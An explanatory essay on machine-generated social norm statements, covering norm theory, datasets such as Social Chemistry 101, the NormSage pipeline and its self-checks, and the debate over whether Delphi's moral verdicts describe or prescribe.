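# Machine-generated social norms: why they can read as authoritative, and what human validation can prevent

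## Social norms, norm statements and three meanings of "authoritative"

Machine-generated social norms are short general sentences, written automatically by a computer program, about how people should behave or how others expect them to behave. Such a sentence, for example "It is rude to interrupt", is a norm statement. A norm generator is any program that writes norm statements, whether it was built for that purpose or is a general chatbot that someone asked about manners. Researchers have been building norm generators since at least 2020, mostly to help conversational software recognize what people find acceptable, and some have worried about how readers would take the output. In *NORMSAGE*, Fung et al. (2022) conceded that automatically generated norms "could be seen as normative and authoritative", and added that they did not intend theirs as a universally binding ethical system.

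NormSage, the system in that paper, extracts norms from conversations. One of its statements is that in India it is polite to keep offering guests food and drink even after they decline. It came from *Outsourced*, a screen comedy about an American salesman sent to India, from which the researchers had 123 turns of dialogue. The statement is plausible and names a country, and most readers outside India cannot easily check it.

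NormSage, like most norm generators, runs on a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each next word (or fragment of a word) given the words before it, and writes by choosing likely continuations one after another. For a text $x$ of $n$ pieces, the model's probability is

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before the $i$-th piece. Training adjusts the model so that this number goes up for the texts in its training collection. Nothing in the formula refers to whether any group of people actually holds a norm. The connection to real manners runs through the texts and the people who wrote them. Deployment means putting a norm generator, or the statements it has written, to use among people outside the research project: in a chatbot, say, or a travel guide, or a filter for online comments.

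### What has to be true for a norm to exist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines social norms as "the informal rules that govern behavior in groups and societies". According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, different disciplines' uses of the term share the idea that a group collectively approves or disapproves of some behavior and backs its view with sanctions, which may be as mild as gossip. Her *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) separates these norms from laws, which a state lays down explicitly, and from moral norms, which people follow whatever others do. For example, "nobody else pays" is a tolerable excuse for not paying one's dues, but nobody accepts "everyone else does it" as an excuse for killing prisoners.

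The word "norm" has two meanings, which cause much of the trouble with norm statements. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what most of them approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people usually do what they approve of, but an experiment on littering showed that they can differ. The researchers watched 139 drivers return to their cars in a hospital garage, where each found a handbill under the windshield wiper and no trash can nearby. The floor had been either strewn with litter or cleared beforehand. In the littered garage 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in the clean one. When a confederate first drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill, the figures were 54% and 6%. Most people disapproved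 of littering at the time, so drivers who littered in the dirty garage were following the descriptive norm against the injunctive one. According to FORRT's teaching chapter *Social Norms*, Bergquist and colleagues replicated this work in 2021 and again found that the state of the surroundings mattered. They also found that a single piece of litter could be enough to start people littering, whereas the original theory predicted that it would discourage littering by drawing attention to the clean floor.

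Bicchieri's own account builds both meanings into one definition. A social norm rests on three things:

- Empirical expectations: people believe that enough of the relevant group conforms.
- Normative expectations: people believe that enough of the group thinks one *ought* to conform, and may punish those who don't.
- A conditional preference: people prefer to conform provided they hold both of those beliefs, and would stop if the beliefs went away.

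A convention, such as which side of the plate the fork goes on, needs only the first and a preference that depends on it.

The second condition concerns beliefs about other people's beliefs, so on Bicchieri's account a norm can exist even though nobody likes it. Suppose every host in a town privately finds it tiresome to press food on guests, but each thinks the others consider it proper, so they all keep doing it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A survey that asked the hosts only for their own opinions would miss the norm.

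Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013), whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets beside Bicchieri's, hold that a norm exists when a significant proportion of a group have attitudes that support a principle and a significant proportion know that they do. By this definition, the town of weary hosts seems to have no norm, because hardly anyone there holds the attitude and so nobody can know that many do. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless makes a more basic objection to defining norms by individuals' attitudes and preferences, and uses Bicchieri as the example. Lawless may be right philosophically, but Bicchieri's definition has a practical advantage for judging a norm statement, because an investigator can ask people about each of its conditions.

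### What would make the Indian statement true

NormSage's sentence that one should "always offer food and drink to guests, even if they decline" has two possible readings. It could mean insisting after a guest refuses, or making the offer every time even though the guest may refuse. The first reading is more interesting, and a visitor is more likely to remember it.

The group is also ambiguous, since "in India" might mean most Indian households, urban middle-class ones, or the people in one comedy. Once the group is specified, the statement is true on Bicchieri's account if enough hosts in it believe that other hosts repeat the offer and that others think a host ought to, and would stop if they learned otherwise. Hosts who press food on people out of affection, whatever anyone expects of them, have a habit but not a norm. If nearly all hosts repeat the offer but nobody would think worse of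 one who didn't, "polite" is the wrong word for what is only a common practice.

To measure social norms, Krupka and Weber (2013), whose method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, asked people to rate how socially appropriate various actions were and rewarded them for matching the most common answer among the other participants. The reward makes people report what they think the group thinks, which is what a normative expectation is about. To test a hospitality norm, one could describe a host who accepts a guest's first "no" and pay respondents in Lucknow and Chennai for guessing the most common rating in their own city. Dialogue from a screen comedy is much weaker evidence, because it shows what the scriptwriters expected an audience to recognize.

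NormSage also produced a counterpart stating that in America it is more common just to let guests decline. Fung and colleagues present the two as a contrast between cultures, but the first is about what people find polite and the American one is about what people commonly do, so both could be true of the same country.

### What ten words leave out

Most research on norm statements uses a format called the rule of thumb, which joins one judgment ("it is rude") to one action ("to interrupt"). The format comes from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers showed crowd workers one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations, many of them titles of Reddit posts, and collected 292,000 rules of thumb for 104,000 situations, with an average length of ten words. They told the workers to explain the basics of social norms as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule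 had to make sense without further explanation and apply beyond the situation described, without being so general that it became meaningless.

Forbes and colleagues call these rules "descriptive" norms because they gathered people's judgments instead of laying down correct ones. The term can confuse readers, since nearly all the rules state approval or disapproval, which makes them injunctive under Cialdini's definitions. A sentence is "prescriptive" when it is an instruction to the reader rather than a report of what some group does or approves of.

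A ten-word sentence stating a norm cannot also include who holds it, how many people do, when it applies and what the exceptions are. The dataset builders knew this and stored some of the missing information alongside the sentence. Forbes and colleagues had workers record twelve attributes, including how many people would probably agree with the rule, how much cultural pressure people feel about the action, and which person in the situation should heed the rule. Their paper gives the cultural scope as English-speaking North America, but the rules omit it. Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, a collection of rules of thumb about chatbot replies, asked annotators what percentage of people worldwide would agree with each rule. The annotators all lived in the United States, so their answers are guesses, but they still add information that the sentence lacks. Readers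 who see only the text a generator produces get none of this additional information.

More recently, *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) sorted norms along six dimensions: the culture, the situation, whether the norm applies between humans or between a human and an AI system, the kind of conduct, the wording, and the reason people comply (law or informal pressure). "It is rude to interrupt" specifies only the conduct and the wording, so a reader has to supply the other four.

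The format also hides disagreement. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which reused the Social Chemistry data, found that many situations had only a few rules of thumb, and that in most of those, the rules supported only one side of the moral question. To get the other side, the researchers replaced the judgment words with their opposites, for example by negating "It is okay to". The resulting sentences were as well formed as the originals.

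The Indian statement is more specific than most because it names a country, but it gives no region, class or generation. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that norms shift over time, that theirs belong to the period of the conversation they came from, and that the system does not separate levels within a culture, such as Cantonese within Chinese. A reader who has only the sentence could suppose that every Indian host does this, or that there are no exceptions, so that a host should keep pressing sweets on a guest who is fasting or diabetic. The sentence is also written for hosts, but its most likely reader is a visitor, and it doesn't explain whether a visitor should accept on the second offer or the third. A worse inference would be that a guest's refusal in India never means no. A reader may also conclude that hosts everywhere ought to insist. Bicchieri remarks on an ingrained human tendency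 to move from what is to what ought to be, and nothing in a rule of thumb discourages this.

### Rule-like wording, perceived authority and influence

Calling a norm statement authoritative can mean that it has the form of a rule, that the reader grants its source the standing to settle what is right or proper (perceived authority), or that the reader's judgment or conduct measurably changes after reading it (influence). Warnings about norm generators tend to conflate these meanings, although the first describes a text and the other two describe a reader.

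Rule-like wording often comes without the rest. Ziems and colleagues give an exchange in which someone asks a chatbot whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally, and the chatbot answers that it does, to relax. Four rules of thumb apply to the reply: it is bad to use harmful substances, it's okay to try recreational drugs, breaking the law is wrong, and people should be able to use any medical treatment that works. All four have the grammar of a rule. A reader who meets them side by side has no reason to treat any one as the last word, and may well finish with the opinion he or she started with. (Even the wording is not always simple to classify. Cheng and colleagues label a norm from Singapore, that one "must always" address the eldest in the household politely, as descriptive in its mode of expression, because it indicates how people there express the norm.)

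A reader can treat a statement as authoritative even if it states no rule and changes none of the reader's beliefs. Suppose a traveler already expects Indian hosts to insist and asks a colleague from Jaipur about family dinners. The colleague answers with an anecdote about one evening: "My mother asked everyone three times." The traveler takes this as settling the matter, and his beliefs stay the same. Perceived authority also comes in degrees. Trusting the colleague about what hosts in Jaipur approve of is a smaller concession than letting the colleague decide how the traveler should treat guests at home. A reader could likewise trust a chatbot about what people approve of without letting it decide how the reader should behave.

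The drivers in the hospital garage are the clearest case of influence. The share who littered was almost four times as high when there was already litter on the floor. No one had stated a rule about littering to them, and the handbill was about safe driving. The litter had no standing to settle anything, and few of the drivers would have cited it as a reason.

The three meanings also call for different evidence. Anyone can check for rule-like wording by reading the statements. Measuring perceived authority requires asking readers whom they would trust to settle a question of manners, or watching whom they consult when it matters. Measuring influence requires comparing the same people before and after they see a statement, or people who saw it with people who didn't. Readers who shift toward generated statements therefore aren't necessarily deferring to the generator, because they may have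 shifted the way the drivers did. Changing "it is rude" to "some people find it rude" could also remove the rule-like form without changing the statement's influence.

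## How norm generators produce their statements

Most generated norm statements are worded like rules because of instructions that Forbes and colleagues gave to crowd workers in 2020. Within a few years, larger models could produce similarly worded statements when prompted, so researchers no longer needed rules written by people, and crowd workers largely dropped out of the process.

### Training on rules that people wrote

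For Social Chemistry 101, workers wrote one to five rules about each situation. For the situation "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", Forbes and colleagues gave "It's rude to be cheap" as an example of a rule that is too vague, and approved one saying that it's usually OK not to tip cashiers in shops. Of the 137 workers who passed vetting, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. They wrote as if for a five-year-old, so a model trained on their rules also picks up the tone of an adult correcting a child.

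The researchers then fine-tuned several language models on the rules. Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned from a very large general collection of text (its pretraining) and continuing the training on a small specialized set. Here each training example was a single string containing the situation, some of the attribute labels and the rule, and the model learned to continue the string. For a situation $s$ and labels $b$, it estimates

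$$p(r\mid s,b),$$

the probability of each possible rule $r$. Whoever runs the model can therefore steer it. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", workers had written both that people should not steal and that it is OK to want revenge. A user who sets the moral theme to fairness, or to loyalty, pushes the model toward a different rule about the same punch, and someone who later reads the rule sees no trace of the setting.

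The labels controlled the output only loosely. Human raters scored, from 0 to 1, how well the output of GPT-2 XL, one of the fine-tuned models, matched the labels it had received. It scored 0.79 for the moral theme but only 0.38 for the share of people who would agree with the rule. When asked for a rule that nearly everyone accepts, the model often produced something else.

Raters scored each rule's relevance from 1 to 3. The best fine-tuned model reached 2.77, while rules picked at random from the dataset got 1.20. GPT-2 XL scored 2.65 with both pretraining and fine-tuning, but only 1.35, barely above the random picks, when it was fine-tuned on the same rules without pretraining. With pretraining alone, it produced text that did not look like rules at all. These results suggest that the crowd workers mainly taught the model what a rule looks like, and that much of its ability to match rules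 to situations came from the pretraining text, whose authors are unknown. However, the comparison doesn't isolate knowledge of manners, because pretraining also supplies basic command of English.

### Rules about chatbot replies

Ziems and colleagues applied the same format to conversations with chatbots. They started from nearly 5 million questions on a Reddit forum and kept 217,700 in which both the question and the top answer used moral and subjective vocabulary. They put each question to three chatbots of the time, discarded replies that made no sense or had no moral content, and drew 38,000 exchanges from the rest. For each exchange, three workers each wrote one rule, producing 99,000 distinct rules. The workers estimated worldwide agreement with each rule, called consensus, on a five-step scale from "nobody" (under 1%) to "all" (over 99%). They also rated the severity of breaking the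 rule in five steps from "fine" to "worst". The rules were meant to explain the assumptions behind a chatbot's reply, unlike the output of Delphi, a 2021 system that answered moral questions with verdicts.

The generator learns to write a rule $r$ of $N$ pieces when given a question $q$ and a chatbot's answer $a$. Training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(r_i\mid q,a,r_{<i}),$$

which is the average log-probability that the model gives to each next piece of the rule that the worker actually wrote. Consensus and severity appear nowhere in this expression. A rule that its own author thought half the world would reject counts for exactly as much in training as one that the author thought universal, and the model learns to write both in the same flat style.

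Separate models then estimated a rule's consensus and severity from its text. The better of the two had a correlation of 0.59 with the workers' severity ratings and 0.44 with their consensus ratings, compared with 0.30 and 0.17 for the human baseline. One American's guess about worldwide agreement is evidently a poor predictor of another's, so it is unlikely to be a good measure of actual worldwide agreement.

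For the main evaluation, three workers rated each of 200 rules per generator. On relevance, scored from 1 to 5, the models T5 and GPT-2 averaged 4.02 and 4.03, and rules written by people averaged 4.03. The models' rules were also slightly more likely than the human ones to count as well formed. These figures depended on how the models chose their words. GPT-2 scored 3.64 on relevance when it took the likeliest next word at every step, and 4.03 with beam search, a procedure that tracks several partial sentences and favors the one most probable as a whole. Ziems and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes outscore people because the models' more neutral style appeals to a slightly wider range of raters.

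That is a good result for 2022, but it doesn't show that the rules were true. Raters were told to assume that each rule was true and judge how well it applied to the reply, so a model could equal people on this test while writing norms that no group holds. The ratings also varied widely. The best T5 model still wrote irrelevant rules (those rated below 2) nearly 28% of the time, so it could average 4.02 only if almost all its other rules scored close to 5. People's rules had the same average, so some of theirs may well have missed badly too.

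### NormSage, step by step

Generators trained on these two datasets did poorly on a different kind of text. When Fung and colleagues tried them on television dialogue, raters never chose their output as the best for a scene. NormSage needed no such training. It used GPT-3, an OpenAI model large enough to follow a prompt, which is an instruction written in ordinary language. GPT-3 both proposed the norms and then checked them.

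In the first step, discovery, the system splits a transcript into five-line pieces, adds a description of the context, and prompts GPT-3 for the norms each piece reflects. One piece came from *Citizen Khan*, a British comedy about a Pakistani family. In it, a property manager tells Mr. Khan that someone else has the booking, and Mr. Khan talks over him and demands to see the proper manager. From this, GPT-3 produced a norm about listening to others and giving them a chance to speak.

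The second step checks whether the norm is correct. The system shows GPT-3 the sentence, asks "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?", and requests a yes or no with a reason. It then compares the probabilities of the two answers:

$$c=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}.$$

Norms with $c$ below 0.7 are discarded. If GPT-3 gave "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, with the rest going to other words, the norm about interrupting would score 0.9 and be kept.

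The question has two problems. It includes only the sentence and not the dialogue, so the answer rests entirely on what GPT-3 absorbed in training. It also doesn't separate being correct from being acceptable. For example, another NormSage statement is that in Pakistani culture it is not uncommon for a bride and groom not to meet until the wedding day. A "yes" could mean that this happens or that there is nothing wrong with it, and someone who sees that the norm passed a correctness check can't tell which.

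The third step, grounding, asks whether the conversation entails the norm, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. The score is

$$g=\frac{p(\text{entails})+p(\text{contradicts})}{p(\text{entails})+p(\text{contradicts})+p(\text{irrelevant})},$$

and the norm needs at least 0.6. Contradiction counts in its favor because people often reveal a norm by breaking it. Mr. Khan's behavior contradicts "It is rude to interrupt", so the norm would probably pass. But this step establishes only that the scene has something to do with interrupting. It provides no evidence that British Pakistanis, or anyone else, disapprove of it.

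Finally, the system removes duplicates. It turns each norm into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence's content, and discards a new norm if its similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.95, where 1 means the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. It would probably discard "It is rude to interrupt people" if it had already stored "It is rude to interrupt". Embeddings of a sentence and its negation can also be close together, so the filter might discard a norm that contradicts a stored one. Removing repeats also loses the count of how many separate conversations produced the same norm, which would have been at least weak evidence of how common the norm is.

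The statement about Indian hosts shows where a country label can come from. For scenes with characters from different cultures, NormSage first prompts GPT-3 with a plot summary from Wikipedia to identify each character's culture. For *Outsourced*, GPT-3 labeled Todd Anderson American and Puro Indian, and these labels then go into the discovery prompt. The words "In India" therefore probably reflect a film character's nationality, though a reader would naturally assume they came from looking at India.

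The process produced over 20,500 distinct norms, about 1,250 of them specific to a culture, at an average of 8.6 seconds per dialogue. Fung and colleagues say this is more than ten times as fast as human annotation. They had crowd workers rate the norms for 100 English-language scenes on a scale of 1 to 5 and mark the best norm or norms for each scene.

| Generator | Relevance | Well-formedness | Correctness | Marked best |
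|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Social Chemistry 101 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0% |
| GPT-3, prompt only | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 25.5% |
| GPT-3 with self-checks | 3.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 51.3% |
| GPT-3 with self-checks and a more structured prompt | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 70.4% |

GPT-3 alone got a lower correctness rating than either of the older generators, but the self-checks raised its rating from 2.8 to 4.1. "Correct" meant that, to the best of the rater's knowledge, people agree that the norm holds.

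In a separate test of the culture-specific norms, the researchers took pairs of contradictory norms, removed the names of the cultures, and asked people familiar with both cultures to say which norm belonged to which. Participants were right 80% of the time overall and 82% of the time for American and Indian pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the norms match what such people associate with each culture, but a familiar stereotype would pass the test just as easily.

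### When the generator checks its own statements

Fung and colleagues tested NormSage's correctness check, in which GPT-3 judges norms it wrote itself, on 100 norms, half of which people had labeled correct and half incorrect. They compared it with T0++, a model about one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3. The two were about equally accurate, with T0++ right on 82 norms and GPT-3 on 81. T0++ scored higher on AUC (92.0% versus 85.3%), which is the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct norm above a randomly chosen incorrect one. With only 50 norms of each kind, the standard error on each figure is roughly three or four points, so the result is suggestive at best.

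Fung and colleagues explain that GPT-3 was checking its own text and may tend to mark its own content or phrasing as correct. They kept the check anyway, partly because GPT-3 gave more useful reasons for its answers than T0++ did (rated 4.2 out of 5, versus 1.0).

Other researchers have since reported that models prefer their own writing, but recent work makes this a less likely explanation. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model which gets a question wrong is often bad at judging answers to that question, whoever wrote them. They took cases where a model acting as judge had written the worse of two answers, swapped in another model's equally unsuccessful answer, and measured how much the judge's vote changed. In a test of truthfulness, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average vote probability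 of 37.6%, only 9.1 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded what the substituted answers produced. Some models, especially larger ones, still favored their own answers.

GPT-3 may therefore have approved bad norms because whatever in its training led it to write a false statement about Indian hosts would also lead it to answer "yes" when asked whether the statement is correct. This explanation and self-preference call for different checkers. If GPT-3 favors its own statements, any other model will do. If it is repeating an error from training, a second model helps only where its mistakes differ from GPT-3's, and models that learned from much the same web pages may well make the same mistakes about India. NormSage's test can't separate the two explanations, because GPT-3 wrote all 100 norms.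 Having both checkers judge norms from a third model would begin to separate them.

The evidence on self-checking in general is also mixed. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that surveys have found no consensus that language models reliably fix their own mistakes without an outside signal. For norms in particular, Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, found self-checking much less helpful than Fung and colleagues had. They used GPT-3.5 to describe the norms in about 23,000 Chinese conversations, and had people familiar with the culture judge a sample of 726 descriptions. Before any checking, 81% were relevant to their conversation. A self-check raised this to just 82.2% and discarded 27% of the good descriptions.

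A more elaborate check, using several copies of another model, GPT-4o-mini, did better. The copies drew up explicit criteria from a few examples of good and bad output, scored each description against them and decided whether to keep it. This brought the relevant share to 88.4% and lost fewer than 9% of the good descriptions. Both the checking model and the procedure had changed, so it is unclear which helped. GPT-3.5 had left fewer errors to remove than GPT-3, which may be why its self-check achieved so little, though the figures are only weak evidence for this.

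### Asking a general model

By 2026 a norm generator could be one line in a prompt. *Reading the Room* (2026) gives a model a conversation and instructs it to "Provide a summary of the normative criteria in one to two sentences." Another prompt then has a model edit a reply to fit that summary. A single request replaces the separate steps of discovery, scoring and filtering, and its output is used directly.

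Models no longer need special training to generate norms, though it still has some uses. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a small open model trained to write norms with general commercial models that had only a prompt. Another model used each generator's norms to answer questions where local customs mattered, and the researchers counted the answers that included at least one point matching a reference norm. The share was 84.3% with norms from Claude Opus 5.5, 82.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 76.8% with the trained generator and 74.9% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The trained generator did better than Opus on the share of points that matched. In a smaller comparison scored by humans, the same open model without the training, but with three examples in its prompt, scored 75% against 73% for the trained version, a difference well within the margin of error.

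The concern about models checking their own work remains, and it now applies to training data too. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write scenarios around existing norm statements, and the same model family then reviewed the results. They warn that this review can miss cultural assumptions or omissions that the writer and reviewer share. In Social Chemistry 101, a person had at least written each training rule.

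Purpose-built generators are still used where the model has to be small or the input is unusual. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take a first-person image as input and write a short norm cue for a second model that plans a robot's actions. One of the eleven tasks is to avoid interrupting people. The cue identified the right norm in 67.3% of 550 simulated scenes. Nobody has to read these cues, so how readers would take them may not matter, but a wrong cue can still misdirect the robot.

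General models will also write norms that nobody holds yet. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) prompts a model to turn a management goal into one social norm for a society of simulated agents, with a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, and a means of enforcement and appeal. The model is drafting a rule, so no group's opinion could make the statement true or false. Yet a model could write "Do not interrupt a speaker" in response to either this prompt or a request to describe British manners, and a reader could not tell which from the wording.

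An ordinary chatbot also produces a norm statement when someone asks it whether it is rude to interrupt in Finland. It answers at once, without drawing on a transcript of Finns talking, and the statement doesn't have to reach a minimum score. NormSage's checks were weak, but it did store its reasons for accepting each norm, so an investigator could read them later.

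## Whether a system can describe norms without prescribing them

A chatbot that answers "Yes, it's rude to interrupt in Finland" could be reporting what Finns think or telling the user how to behave. Researchers have argued about whether norm generators describe or prescribe since October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of conduct. Its builders held that Delphi only describes people's moral views, but critics answered that a system that issues moral judgments also prescribes.

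### Delphi and its claim to describe

Delphi returns "it's good" for "helping a friend", "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news", and "it's rude" for "throwing a meatball". The action the user types and Delphi's judgment together form a rule of thumb like those in Social Chemistry 101.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments they compiled from existing datasets. These training examples represent far fewer separate opinions, because about 87% of them come from the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101. The researchers multiplied the rules by turning actions into questions, attaching the original situation, and reversing a rule's judgment and marking the result as something to disagree with. Delphi's answers matched crowd workers' judgments 92.8% of the time on examples held back from training.

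Jiang and colleagues took their method for Delphi from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed studying morality by collecting many people's judgments about particular cases and looking for patterns. Rawls thought the procedure could also support conclusions about how people ought to act. Jiang and colleagues said that such conclusions would need further arguments, which they did not offer, and that their aim was "only to develop a descriptive model of human moral commonsense".

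### The argument that a verdict always prescribes

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, rejected this claim. They extended the criticism from Delphi to every model of its kind in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). Their central argument has three steps:

1. A moral judgment says how an action or a state of the world ought to be, and so ranks some possibilities above others.
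2. Delphi issues a moral judgment about anything a user types in.
3. Delphi's output therefore prescribes, whatever its builders intend.

Talat and colleagues accept that a representative collection of judgments could help measure what a population thinks. They say Delphi would then be a new survey method, which its builders should justify by comparing it with surveys, ethnographies and behavioral experiments. But they object to generating a new verdict from a record of many people's judgments.

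Talat and colleagues also note that the Delphi team called its training data a "moral textbook", which they argue a descriptive model would not need. In the first version of the Delphi paper, three of its authors marked in bold the outputs they deemed "approximately correct", including the advice that one shouldn't drink coffee when pregnant. The critics cite this as description turning into endorsement. That reading is plausible, though the three may only have meant that most people would agree with those answers.

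The argument's weak point is the phrase "moral judgment", which can mean a sentence or an act. "Stealing is wrong" has the same content in a sermon, a court transcript and a villain's speech in a novel, but only the preacher is making a moral judgment. The conclusion follows only if Delphi's output is an act of judging, or if readers have good reason to take it for one. Talat and colleagues say that providing ethical judgments is normative "regardless of context", which is too strong, because a court transcript can record a judgment without making one.

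When nothing marks "it's bad" as a report of what people think, readers naturally take it to mean that the thing is bad. The Delphi team's own definitions support this, because Delphi's replies look like the team's example of a prescriptive statement. In a July 2022 revision that replied to their critics, Jiang and colleagues gave "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a descriptive statement and "abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a prescriptive one.

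### The weight of an ox

Delphi's builders relied on large numbers of crowd workers, and Talat and colleagues question what such numbers can establish about morality. They recall a contest in which many people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close to the truth. Averaging works there for a reason that is easy to write down. If the ox weighs $w$ and the $i$-th person's guess is off by $e_i$, the average of $n$ guesses is

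$$w+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i.$$

When people guess an ox's weight independently and err in both directions, their average error approaches zero as the crowd grows. If they share a bias, the average error approaches that bias instead, but someone can detect it by weighing the ox. Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no single answer to check against in this way, and that the average view often just reflects the status quo. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which is common in much of Europe and the majority view in some areas. Asking more people from those areas would not correct it.

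Jiang and colleagues reply that their method doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist. If moral truths exist, pooled judgments may approach them, just as pooled guesses approach the number of marbles in a jar. If they don't, the pooled judgments are still a first approximation of the morality people have constructed. They agree with their critics about shared prejudice, and want principles of justice to correct the crowd's judgments.

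For a purely descriptive system, though, the ox comparison is less damaging than it looks, because opinion does have a true value. If 60 of 100 people in some town think it rude to mow the lawn at night, then 60% is simply the right answer. The trouble is that Delphi doesn't report it. Talat and colleagues assume that the builders trained Delphi by minimizing

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(j_n\mid s_n),$$

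where $j_n$ is the judgment that a person gave about situation $s_n$. For situations that many people have judged, this quantity is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people giving each answer. An ideally trained model would therefore assign 0.6 to "it's rude" and 0.4 to "it's fine", and the minority would vanish only when the system displayed a single reply. Displaying the probabilities would then turn the verdict back into something like a poll result.

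Delphi's probabilities were poor evidence of how much people disagreed. In *Apolitical Intelligence?*, Rystrøm (2023) took social questions from ISideWith, a website where millions of Americans have answered questions about policy, and rewrote them as statements for Delphi to judge. Rystrøm measured contention as $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of respondents who said yes. This is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a split of 90 to 10. Rystrøm compared it with how evenly Delphi divided its probability among "yes", "no" and "neutral", and found no relation between the two. Delphi was confident about most questions, however much people disagreed. It may have done better on everyday conduct, such as lawn mowing, than on these policy questions.

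### Whose views Delphi described

A description of moral opinion has to be about some group's opinion. Rystrøm also measured how closely Delphi's probability of "yes" matched the share of each political party's supporters who said yes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.11 higher for Democrats than for all respondents together, and 0.14 lower for Republicans. People choose whether to visit ISideWith, so its respondents aren't a representative sample of the American public. Even so, a gap of this size between the parties makes it hard to describe Delphi as reporting a national consensus.

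Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks. Its answers put the most weight on personal autonomy, and on care and fairness, and the least on loyalty to one's group. It agreed with every scenario in which everyone's welfare counts equally and rejected every one in which someone does harm for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues had expected its answers to resemble those of young, English-speaking North Americans, and they broadly did. Delphi agreed with all the statements in one part of a questionnaire, so the researchers improvised by writing mildly opposed versions and counting how many it rejected. The ranking may depend on how those versions were worded.

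Some of Delphi's answers don't describe anyone's norms. It judged drum practice okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and judged genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Read as descriptions of what people believe, these answers are false, since it would be hard to find a community that thinks drumming becomes rude at 12:30.

Delphi's builders tested it for bias in a way that does not fit easily with pure description. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make about 8,000 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and the researchers counted each disagreement as an error. If a population denied some group a right, an opinion survey would treat that as a finding. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%, so some of the original errors may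 have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than any view about what they deserve. The team then retrained the model on further judgments, chosen partly to reduce such errors, and disagreement with the original sentences fell by about half. They openly described their aims as primarily descriptive, with some allowance for counteracting bias. Few people would object to the correction, but it meant the builders had begun to decide which of the crowd's opinions the model should repeat.

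Jiang, Hwang and colleagues narrowed the claim in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the later journal version of the work. They present Delphi as predicting the judgments of participants in the United States, who they say were mainly educated, white crowd workers. This is a better descriptive claim than one about "people" because it names a population against which others can check the model. Delphi's replies still don't mention that population.

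### Who can argue with a verdict, and who answers for it

Talat and colleagues also argue that a society's ethics develop through dispute, an objection that doesn't depend on how well Delphi matches the crowd. People ended slavery, for example, by rejecting norms that many of their contemporaries accepted. They describe a model that turns existing judgments into verdicts as "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without giving anyone a way to take part or argue back.

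A Delphi user could disagree with a verdict. The team took about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, had annotators correct the answers they thought wrong, and used the results in retraining. But the researchers picked the queries and hired the annotators, so a user who objected to a verdict had no way to get it changed. The loss of debate seems a modest worry while Delphi is a web page that people visit out of curiosity, but it becomes serious if the verdict decides something, such as whether a comment appears on a forum.

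The other objection concerns responsibility. A crowd worker who writes "it's rude" has made a judgment and could in principle defend it. Delphi recombines thousands of such judgments into a verdict on a case that none of those workers may have considered, and its builders say they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the data. So no particular person holds the verdict or has to justify it. Talat and colleagues add that European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions, but that a principled challenge would be difficult if the moral prediction were buried inside a larger system.

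They conclude that models like Delphi are "unsafe at any accuracy", because even a perfect imitation of the crowd would leave nobody to argue with. That argument is persuasive if the model gives verdicts, but much less so if it reports opinions. A polling company is responsible for its sample and arithmetic, but nobody needs to answer for the opinions it reports, because the company doesn't present them as true. If Delphi's output were this kind of report, the Allen Institute could take responsibility for its accuracy, and accuracy would be most of what mattered.

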